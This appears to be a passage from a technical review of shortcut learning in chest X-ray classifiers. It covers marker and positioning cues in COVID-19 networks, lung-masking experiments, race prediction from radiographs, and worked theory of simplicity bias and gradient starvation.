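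The team tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's predictions. In each of 100 images, they replaced the 10% of pixels ranked most important with the matching pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This generally raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than replacing the same number of random pixels did.

Several developers of COVID-19 classifiers had also drawn saliency maps and reported no shortcuts, but they published maps for only one to three radiographs each. COVID-Net's developers, for example, showed three. When DeGrave and colleagues trained the same design on similar data, it did much worse on external images, so they suspect that COVID-Net had learned shortcuts. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Janizek told the Allen School.

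### Turning negative images into positive ones

The maps show which features a particular classifier used. To find the features available to any classifier, the team trained generative networks on the images without using the classifiers. One generator altered negative images until a second network could no longer distinguish them from real positive ones, and another generator did the reverse. Each altered image also had to be convertible back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

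Besides the haze in the lungs and the changed borders, the generators often added or removed side markers and annotations. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the classifiers on the altered images, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. The alterations had reversed most of the rankings, so the classifiers had learned at least some of these differences.

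The result is strong evidence that the generators changed most of what the classifiers relied on. But the generators changed real signs, such as the haze, together with the markers and borders, so the result can't separate their effects. Generated images may also contain faint artefacts that affect a classifier but that a radiologist can't see.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

Editing one feature by hand avoids that problem. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In other negative images, they copied the collarbones and shoulders to the top corners, where these tended to appear in the positive collections.

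They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to COVID-19. A log odds of $z$ corresponds to $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so zero means 50%, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These are the results for four single images:

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
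|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative image with shoulders at the top | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Another negative image with shoulders at the top | −8.75 | −3.33 | 0.02% | 3.5% |

The marker swap lowered the log odds by 5.63 in the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. In the negative image, it raised the log odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The first shoulder edit raised the odds several hundredfold, whether we use the published log-odds shift of 6.57 or the difference of 6.47 between the two printed outputs.

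Yet none of the four edits pushed the probability across 50%. The network still rated the positive image about 99% likely to show COVID-19 after its marker was removed, so something else in the image must have kept the score high. That could have been another shortcut, such as the borders or the position of the shoulders, or haze in the lungs. The third image stayed under 1% because the rest of it still resembled the negative collection or because its lungs looked healthy. A cue can therefore have a large effect on the score without deciding the diagnosis, and a developer who checked only whether the diagnosis flipped would have concluded that the marker didn't matter.

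Pasting any patch into a radiograph might change the network's score, so the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the positive image, no random patch lowered the score as much as the marker did ($p=0.001$). In the negative image, the $p$-value of 0.005 implies that four of the 1,000 patches raised the score more than the marker did. Those four may have overlapped the marker or contained another strong cue. The $p$-values for the first and second shoulder edits were 0.005 and 0.007.

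Four images are too few to show how a network generally behaves. DeGrave reports larger checks on randomly chosen images from Dataset II, using 20 images with markers (half of them positive) to test the markers and 20 negative images to test the shoulders. In all 40, the targeted edit had a larger effect than the average random patch. This is the best evidence that networks trained on one data set routinely use at least two such features.

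The shoulder result is a little less certain than the marker result. The team copied the shoulders, so the edited image contained them twice, and the copies covered whatever had been in the top corners, possibly including a marker. The random patches controlled for this in the single images, where they were placed in the same corners, but not in the 20-image check, where they were placed at random positions. The team also didn't change the marker and the shoulders in the same image, which would be necessary to measure how much one makes up for the other.

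Newer image generators allow less crude edits. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* takes a radiograph, produces a version in the other projection and a control image, and compares a classifier's predictions on all three.

That 2026 paper reports that such comparisons expose shortcuts that measuring accuracy alone would not reveal. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds or removes diseases in a radiograph. Tests with the tool showed that networks can use shortcuts other than markers and positioning. Networks trained to detect many diseases at once used signs of one disease to predict another, so sicker patients received higher scores for every disease.

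### Shortcuts that still work at another hospital

A good score on external data would not have shown that these networks were free of shortcuts, because a shortcut can work on external data too. It does so only if the network can recognise the feature in the new images and the feature has the same relation to the disease there.

DeGrave and colleagues tested recognition by retraining the DenseNet to predict projection and patient sex. The AUC was about 0.95 or higher for both, on internal and external images alike. The relation to the disease is a separate matter, and the make-up of the four collections shows how much it can vary:

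| | NIH-CXR14 (negative) | GitHub-COVID (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

In Dataset II, AP images are far more common among the positives, and a classifier that used projection alone would have an AUC of about 0.77. In Dataset I, AP images are less common among the positives, and the same classifier would have an AUC of about 0.43, worse than chance. The age difference also reverses between the datasets, with COVID-19 patients older than the others in Dataset I and younger in Dataset II.

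In both data sets, the share of women is about 8 percentage points lower in the positive collection than in the negative one. A network that learned to associate men with COVID-19 in one data set would therefore gain from it in the other, but the gain would be small because sex alone gives an AUC of about 0.54. Positioning may matter more. In average images of the four collections, the shoulders and borders seem to differ between positives and negatives in a similar way in both data sets, even though projection does not. DeGrave therefore counts these aspects of positioning among the shortcuts that transfer.

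DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared on external images, and transferable shortcuts presumably supplied part of the rest. The conclusion is plausible, but the audit doesn't measure how much came from real signs. A shortcut whose relation to the disease reverses, as projection's does, pushes predictions in the wrong direction and can hide some real ability to detect the disease, while a shortcut that transfers inflates the external AUC. An external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 could therefore be higher or lower than the same network would achieve from the lungs alone.

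## What happens when some of the revealing features are removed?

Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs in their COVID-19 radiographs, removing the markers, text and borders, then retrained four standard networks on the lung-only images. On a collection assembled from several archives, the retrained networks scored about as well as those trained on the full images.

### Retraining on the lungs alone

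That collection was COVIDxB8, a version of COVIDx. All its negative images came from the pneumonia set labelled by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and its positive images came from five other repositories, so source and label were completely confounded. The comparison set, BIMCV, took both classes from the same 11 medical centres, and every image in it had a laboratory test from the same day. A network can't do well on BIMCV by recognising which archive an image came from, though the 11 centres may still differ from one another.

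Each test set contained 300 positive and 300 negative images. These are the precision and recall of the networks trained on COVIDxB8:

| Network | COVIDxB8, whole images | COVIDxB8, lungs only | BIMCV, whole images | BIMCV, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
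| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.71 |

When there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy can be calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$. The network flags a fraction $R(1-P)/P$ of the negatives, and its accuracy is the average of $R$ and the fraction of negatives it doesn't flag. On COVIDxB8, the average accuracy of the four networks was 90.5% with whole images and 90.2% with lungs only. On BIMCV, it rose from 58% to 61%.

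Dhont and colleagues concluded that masking had left the bias in place, and the COVIDxB8 scores support this conclusion. But the small rise in accuracy on BIMCV suggests that masking changed what the networks learned. DenseNet201 gained 7 percentage points, ResNet50 and VGG19 gained 3 to 5, and InceptionV3 gained nothing. The standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, so some of the gain may be due to chance. If the gain is real, the networks lost some useless cues and became slightly better at recognising the disease, while their internal scores stayed the same.

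Networks trained on BIMCV never scored well. With whole images, their average accuracy was 70% on BIMCV and 63% on COVIDxB8. With only the lungs visible, it was 66% and 68%. The gap between internal and external performance disappeared, as we would expect if masking had removed some cues peculiar to BIMCV. Some of BIMCV's positive patients had normal-looking X-rays, which probably explains part of the low scores.

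### Reversing the sources

Dhont and colleagues also swapped the classes between the two collections, combining BIMCV's positives with COVIDxB8's negatives in one new set and COVIDxB8's positives with BIMCV's negatives in the other. Networks trained on either set reached a precision of at least 0.94 and a recall of at least 0.84 on unseen images from the same set. Testing each network on the other set is a reversed-source test, because the archive that supplied positives in training now supplies negatives, and vice versa.

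Recall fell to between 0.04 and 0.08 in one direction and to between 0.42 and 0.80 in the other. The second range looks much better until one works out how many negatives the networks flagged:

| Training set | Test images | Share flagged as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV positives, COVIDxB8 negatives | BIMCV negatives | About 95–100% |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDxB8 negatives | COVIDxB8 positives | 42–80% |
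| COVIDxB8 positives, BIMCV negatives | BIMCV positives | 4–8% |
| COVIDxB8 positives, BIMCV negatives | COVIDxB8 negatives | About 17–45% |

The networks gave nearly every BIMCV image the label that BIMCV images had carried in training, whether that was COVID-19 positive or negative. The results for COVIDxB8 images are less extreme, probably because the dataset's positives and negatives come from different archives. A network trained on the COVIDxB8 negatives had seen only RSNA images from that dataset, so the COVIDxB8 positives were new to it. The experiment therefore reversed the role of BIMCV but not, strictly speaking, that of COVIDxB8.

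This is very clear evidence of source recognition, but the test used whole images, so the networks may have relied on text and borders that masking would have removed. Dhont and colleagues didn't repeat the test on images showing only the lungs. The evidence against their masked networks is the fall in accuracy from 90% on COVIDxB8 to 61% on BIMCV, which is less direct.

### Was the remaining cue intensity?

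Dhont and colleagues attributed the remaining bias to "overall intensities", but their masks also left the size and outline of the lungs, much of the heart's border and parts of the shoulder blades in view. The experiment can't separate the effect of these anatomical cues from that of intensity.

Masking even makes the image's average brightness depend on lung size. If the lungs fill a share $a$ of the image and have an average brightness $m$, and everything else is black, the whole image has an average brightness of $a \times m$. Lungs that fill 30% of the image therefore make it 25% brighter than equally bright lungs that fill 24%. A network that averages its features over the whole image, as many do, could detect this difference without tracing the lungs' outline.

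Equalisation also does not rule out brightness as a cue. The researchers seem to have equalised the images before masking them, so the lungs could still be darker in one archive than in another.

Two further experiments could separate shape from intensity. One would train networks on silhouettes with the lungs filled in white, which keeps their shape and size but removes contrast and texture. The other would use patches of equal size from inside the lungs, which keeps contrast and texture but removes the outline. If networks could identify an image's source archive in both experiments, the cues would be redundant, and it would be a mistake to look for a single cue responsible.

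A network can react strongly to the size of a mask. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look at the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The researchers gave some networks only the disc, with the rest of the photograph blacked out, and these networks reached an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0.

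The patients' eyes had not changed. Apparently, the networks had either learned to associate a larger visible area with glaucoma or were reacting to the thin rim of retina that the larger masks exposed. Either way, the edge of the mask affected the score, and there is no obvious reason why lung masks would not have the same effect.

### Cropping and resizing the lungs

Lung size is easier to hide if one also crops the image to the lungs and enlarges it to a fixed size. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) did this with 2,678 radiographs from eight sources in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. A network drew the lung masks, and the researchers checked them and redrew the failed ones. They then expanded the masks slightly, cropped each image to its mask and resized it to 300 by 300 pixels. This removes most information about where the lungs lay in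 the frame and how much of it they filled. It keeps the shape of the lungs, the width of the gap between them, contrast and texture.

Unlike Dhont and colleagues, they tested directly whether a network could still identify an image's source as GitHub-COVID, the RSNA set, or anything else. They used the F1 score, which combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$ and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The average F1 score fell from 0.93 with whole images to 0.78 with segmented ones, but the score for the RSNA set was still 0.91. The average covers only the two named collections, so if the 0.78 and 0.91 come from the same network, the score for GitHub-COVID must have fallen to about 0.65.

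That is a large reduction, but it gives less protection than the average suggests. Most of the images without COVID-19 came from the RSNA set, and most of those with COVID-19 came from GitHub-COVID. To exploit this, a network only has to recognise the RSNA set and treat anything else as COVID-19.

Segmentation also lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19 itself, from 0.94 to 0.83. The score for other kinds of pneumonia fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, and that for normal lungs hardly changed. Teixeira and colleagues regard the lower scores as more realistic. They suggest that the original networks had used the words "AP Portable", which appear on images of patients too ill to stand. This is plausible because their saliency maps for whole images often highlighted the upper corners, where such labels usually are. However, a mask can also remove real evidence, for example where pneumonia has made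 the edge of a lung as white as the tissue around it. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the lost cue was a shortcut.

The saliency maps for segmented images are weaker evidence. They mostly highlighted the lungs, but almost everything else in the images was black, so there was little else to highlight. A network that recognised the archive from the contrast of the lungs would produce a similar map.

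Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks on COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID and tested them on COVID-19 images from other collections, and the reverse. The average F1 score was 0.74, and the AUC reached 0.9. They concluded that the networks were identifying COVID-19 and not the source of the images. But RSNA images served as negatives in both training and testing, and they had shown that a network could recognise these images after segmentation. A network that had learned to separate RSNA images from all others could therefore have done well in this test. They partly acknowledge this problem by calling the test "not completely bias-free".

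The two studies reach different conclusions about segmentation mainly because they measured different things. Dhont and colleagues measured the diagnosis score in a completely confounded set, where one surviving shortcut can keep the score high even if masking removes the others. Teixeira and colleagues measured source recognition and found that it became harder, perhaps partly because they also cropped the images. The results are compatible because masking removes some information about the source but leaves enough for a network to exploit. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar result with raw images from better-documented sources. Cropping to the lungs removed most of the dates, letters and arrows, but the researchers still found reasons to doubt that their models were using signs of COVID-19.

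### Hiding the lungs instead

The converse experiment hides the lungs and keeps the rest of the image. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) scaled each radiograph so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and placed a black square in the middle. The largest square was 300 pixels wide, which covered most of the lungs and left a strip only 30 pixels wide along two sides. They then trained AlexNet to recognise which of four collections an image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999.

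They next tried to remove two of the most likely cues by equalising the contrast and trimming the images to similar proportions, with a smaller square of 240 pixels. The AUCs still ranged from 0.92 to 0.997, but the treatment reduced the number of GitHub-COVID images that the network assigned to the right collection from 88 to 59 out of 144.

In another experiment, again with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate GitHub-COVID from two of the other collections, then tested it with negatives from the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH-CXR14, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was a set of children's X-rays. The network had learned what the negatives in training looked like and tended to classify unfamiliar images as COVID-19. The last result is worse than chance because the children's X-rays looked unlike either of the negative collections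 used in training.

These experiments show that the area around the lungs reveals an image's source, but not that a network trained on whole images would use that area. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues came closer to testing for redundancy by changing the visible area in steps and training a network at each step to distinguish pneumonia from controls. One series started with the lungs alone and gradually added background, and the other started with the whole image and gradually removed the lungs.

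With the lungs completely hidden, the AUC was still about 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on the RSNA set and 0.74 on CheXpert. On PadChest, adding background to the lungs steadily improved the score, so the background contained information that the lungs lacked. On CheXpert, the background was informative by itself but added almost nothing once the lungs were visible, which is the pattern that redundant cues produce.

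The CheXpert result doesn't show what the lungs and the background have in common. It could be the look of a particular machine, which affects the whole image, or it could be illness. A patient with severe pneumonia may have hazy lungs and be X-rayed in bed. The haze and the signs of bed rest would then be redundant, even though one is a sign of disease and the other is a shortcut.

### Five versions of the same radiographs

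Sourget and colleagues compared both kinds of masking on 93,203 PadChest radiographs. They trained networks to detect five conditions from five versions of the images: the whole image, the image with the lungs removed along their outline, the image with a rectangle around the lungs removed, the outlined lungs alone, and the rectangle alone. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs. It also encloses most of the heart, so removing it takes out much more than the lungs.

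Networks trained and tested on the same version did well in every case. For pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, it was 0.74 even with the whole rectangle missing. A simple model given only each patient's birth year and sex and the projection reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks therefore got more predictive information from the margins of the radiograph than this model could extract from those three facts.

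Surprisingly, networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, where their AUCs for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) were close to chance or below it. This suggests that they depended on the area around the lungs, but they had not been retrained on masked images, and the lungs-only images were less like their training images. The similarity between the networks' internal representations of masked and whole images was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only lungs. (A value of 1 would mean that the representations pointed in the same direction.) Some of the drop in AUC may therefore come from unfamiliar input, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiments with deleted pixels.

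The results for the eye photographs were closer to what one would hope. A network that saw only the optic disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for whole photographs, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed. These figures suggest that the networks were using the right part of the image, but they were probably using the wrong feature within it, which only the experiment with enlarged masks revealed.

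Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read 75 images to check whether the remaining parts of the radiographs showed any disease. There were 35 instances of the five conditions among the images without lungs, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs had been removed. Removing the lungs therefore leaves some real evidence of disease, which may also include fluid at the edge of the chest. The resident's failure to find the other 33 instances makes shortcuts more likely but doesn't prove that no disease was visible, since networks can detect things that radiologists can't.

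### Removing one candidate after another

Neural networks can recognise patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, although radiologists know of no feature that would let them do so. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used the race that patients had reported, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. Networks each trained on one of three large collections identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on images from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other collections.

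The researchers first tested whether possible explanations could predict race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55 and the disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. They then removed or degraded parts of the images:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for recorded race |
|---|---|
| Only images with no finding of disease | 0.91–0.95 |
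| Brightness capped, to remove bone density | 0.96 and 0.945 for Black patients in two collections |
| Resolution of 160 by 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by saliency maps covered | At least 0.67 |

The researchers also divided the images into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to how well the networks recognised race, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Networks could use either the coarse structure or the fine detail. After the researchers filtered out the coarse structure, the image no longer looked like an X-ray to the radiologists on the team, but the network could still recognise race.

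This is strong evidence that the information is spread across the image and that no single region is necessary. It's weaker evidence for many separate cues, because a single cue, such as a subtle difference in texture, could be present everywhere and survive the removal of any square. The filtering results make a single cue less likely, since the network could do without either coarse or fine patterns, but they don't show which cues remain.

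Blurring and noise did reduce the score considerably, and the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. That AUC might mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest, or simply that balancing the diseases left fewer images for training. Gichoya and colleagues also tried to remove bone by capping the brightness at 60%, but they had no way to check whether traces of it remained.

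*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reaches a different conclusion for ultrasound videos of the heart, attributing race predictions to known confounders. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, but they were less accurate for race and did not transfer well to other institutions. The result shows that an explanation that fails for one kind of image may hold for another, but it doesn't refute the findings on chest X-rays, because the kind of image is different.

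In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, the researchers took a network trained to detect disease, froze its weights and trained only a new final layer to predict race. That layer reached an AUC of 0.86. The network had therefore encoded information about race without being trained to, although this doesn't show that its disease scores depended on that information.

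### Telling the explanations apart

If a model still scores well after researchers remove a cue, it may be using another shortcut, real signs of disease, or traces of the cue they meant to remove. The last possibility is the easiest to check, by training a new network to predict the cue from the altered images. If that network can still estimate the original size of the lungs after cropping and resizing, perhaps from blur, the removal was incomplete. Failure is less conclusive, because a better network might succeed.

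To tell whether a network is using another shortcut or signs of disease, researchers need test images in which the source no longer predicts the label. These images must be altered in the same way as the training images, or the network may fail just because they look unfamiliar. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on masked images, then tested them on whole images from NIH-CXR14. Networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, but performance could have dropped either because their shortcuts no longer worked or because the test images included lungs.

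If the altered test set contains positives and negatives from each source in equal proportions, a network that relies only on the source falls to chance. If the link between source and diagnosis is reversed, it falls below chance. A network that recognises the disease keeps its score in both cases, if the disease is equally visible in the new images. Most networks will probably score somewhere in between, because they use both the source and the disease.

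The lungs-only results of Dhont and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. On the same masked COVIDxB8 images, networks trained on COVIDxB8 were right 90% of the time and networks trained on BIMCV 68% of the time. Only the COVIDxB8 networks could learn from the difference between that dataset's archives. Some of the 22-point gap may come from clearer examples of COVID-19 in the COVIDxB8 training set. But on BIMCV's masked images, the COVIDxB8 networks did slightly worse than the BIMCV networks, at 61% against 66%, so they were not generally better at recognising the disease. Most of their advantage on COVIDxB8 therefore probably came from shortcuts that were still visible inside the lung masks.

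## Why does a network turn to another shortcut and not to the disease?

After developers remove one shortcut, the retrained network learns whichever remaining cues predict the label best or are easiest to learn. In a badly confounded dataset, those cues are likely to be other shortcuts.

### Three cues of different accuracy

Suppose that half the training images are positive and that each image contains three cues: a side marker, the size of the heart and a lesion (a visible patch of disease). Each cue indicates either "positive" or "negative". In training, the marker is correct 99% of the time, heart size 90% and the lesion 75%, and their errors are independent given the label. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate classifier gives a cue with accuracy $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and computes

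$$\ln\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})}=\pm4.60\pm2.20\pm1.10,$$

with a plus sign for each cue that indicates "positive". The marker always decides the diagnosis, because 4.60 is more than 2.20 and 1.10 combined. If developers remove the marker and retrain, heart size always decides, because 2.20 is more than 1.10. The lesion decides only when both are gone.

Suppose a second hospital uses the same classifier. There, the marker and heart size are unrelated to the disease, but the lesion indicates it as reliably as before.

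| Cues in the images | Deciding cue | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at the second hospital | AUC at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, heart size, lesion | Marker | 99% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Heart size, lesion | Heart size | 90% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Lesion | Lesion | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |

Removing each shortcut seems to make the classifier worse in training. At the second hospital, accuracy improves only when the last shortcut is gone. The AUC rises earlier because the lesion still affects the ranking of images whose other cues match.

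If a patient has a lesion but a normal-sized heart and the marker typical of negative images, the classifier assigns a 0.3% probability of disease. Without the marker the probability is 25%, and without heart size as well it is 75%.

The classifier at each stage is the most accurate one that the training data allow, so the switch to another shortcut does not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. The way networks learn also biases them toward certain features.

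### How a strong cue slows the learning of a weak one

A second example, a logistic regression on two cues, shows the effect of training itself. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let both cues predict it perfectly but on different scales, so that the strong cue has the value $3y$ and the weak cue the value $y$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the output in favour of the correct label, called the margin, is

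$$m=3w_1+w_2.$$

The usual training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=\frac{3}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Both weights start at zero and $w_1$ always grows three times as fast as $w_2$, so $w_1=3w_2$. The strong cue contributes $3w_1=9w_2$ to the margin and the weak cue contributes $w_2$, a ratio of 9:1. The strong cue's scale of 3 counts twice because it makes $w_1$ grow faster and also multiplies $w_1$ in the output.

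The margin itself grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=3\,\frac{dw_1}{dt}+\frac{dw_2}{dt}=\frac{10}{1+e^{m}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^{m}-1=10t.$$

If developers delete the strong cue and retrain, only $w_2$ remains. The 10 becomes a 1, so $m+e^{m}-1=t$. The weak cue alone can still reach any given margin, but training takes ten times as long.

A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the correct label. With both cues, training reaches this margin at $t=15.2$, and the weak cue supplies only 0.5 of it. Blanking out the weak cue in this trained model lowers the probability only to 98.9%, so most people would underestimate how much the network can come to rely on it. If developers delete the strong cue and retrain until $t=152$, the weak cue supplies the full margin of 5. Even if they stop at $t=15.2$ again, the weak cue supplies a margin of 2.6, or a probability of 93%.

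The ablation thus greatly understates how much the next model could rely on the weak cue, which was perfectly predictive all along. The weak cue's weight stayed small because the weights on both cues are trained on the same error signal, $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when the margin $m$ reaches 5. The strong cue had removed most of the error before the weak cue's weight had grown.

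### Simplicity bias

Real networks can be far more one-sided than 9:1. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the cue allows. Their simple cue needed one threshold. Each complex cue needed four, because its positives and negatives alternated in five bands.

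Researchers trained three kinds of network on one simple cue and 49 complex ones. Performance stayed perfect when they shuffled the complex cues among the test examples, but fell to chance when they shuffled the simple cue. The networks had ignored all 49 complex cues, and a wide network with one hidden layer did the same when there were 249.

Shah and colleagues then deleted the simple cue and retrained on the same number of examples. The new networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex cues. So the original networks could have learned these cues from the same amount of data, but didn't while the simple cue was there.

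Networks can also rely on a simple cue when more complex cues are more accurate. When the simple cue was correct only 95% of the time, fully connected networks still used it alone and scored about 95%, although the complex cues would have allowed 100%. In image tests, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard designs, including the DenseNet-121 that DeGrave and colleagues used for COVID-19, relied only on the digit, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

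Researchers chose these artificial data because they can say exactly what the cues are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for such extreme behaviour came from semi-synthetic images because no general definition of a "feature" existed. A radiograph doesn't divide cleanly into separate cues, as an image made from a digit and a truck does, and its cues are noisy, so a network would probably use more of them.

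*MiMu* (2025) found that, in photographs, networks relied heavily on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks when each shortcut was present alone. When both were present, performance on images with mismatched backgrounds was between the results for each shortcut alone, which suggests that the networks relied on watermarks partly in place of backgrounds.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features leave too little gradient for rarer ones, which the network then learns more slowly. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theorem. They write $s_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

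$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

which means that making $i$ stronger reduces what the network finally learns about $j$. They proved that this happens when two coupled features differ in strength. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, with two classes and the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss of the worked example).

Their experiment with coloured digits in effect tests what happens when a shortcut is removed. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network using only shape could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. After the researchers removed colour, the scores were 73.5% and 73.0%.

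Removing the shortcut worked here because the shape of the digit was the only useful cue left. A radiograph without its marker still has other cues, such as borders, contrast and the position of the shoulders.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked which of two cues a network would represent if both predicted the label perfectly. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on them. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, a linear classifier could already read colour most easily from the same networks, and texture least easily. The less favoured cue was sometimes harder to read after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This is another reason why examining a trained network may not reveal which cue a network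 retrained without the favoured one will use.

They also trained a smaller network on strings of zeros and ones. A difficult cue, which required combining several inputs, was correct 90% of the time, and they varied the accuracy of an easy cue. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was correct only 80% of the time.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. To measure how much more a network relied on a shortcut than the shortcut's accuracy justified, they compared the network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. This bias was greater in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units such as ReLUs, which set negative values to zero.

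In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour predicted the label less accurately. This may matter for radiographs because contrast and noise cover the whole image, while a small lesion covers very little of it.

Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off in a two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's scale and $\mu$ measures how far apart the classes are. $\mu$ is 1.28 for a cue that is correct 90% of the time and 0.67 for one that is correct 75% of the time. The lesion in the first example would therefore need about 1.9 times the scale of the heart-size cue to match it. This ratio is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes cues with very little noise and approximates the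 network's behaviour.

### Where the explanations differ

All three groups found that a network can neglect a useful cue, but they explain it differently. Shah and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the decision boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute it to a feature's strength combined with a loss that stops producing useful gradients. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) adds that the starvation theorem describes the trained network and doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

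The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues proved their result for a network with one hidden layer trained with the hinge loss, not cross-entropy. But the hinge loss stops producing any gradient from an example once its margin is large enough, so with this loss too, a cue that the network learns quickly can stop it from learning the others.

Hermann and colleagues also found linear models relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the 9:1 ratio in the worked example, but the data differ. Their cues were correct at most 90% of the time, so the two classes overlapped. When classes overlap like this, a linear model has a single best set of weights, which compensates for the scale of each cue. In the worked example both cues are perfect, so many combinations of weights fit the labels, and the scale of the cues determines which combination training finds.

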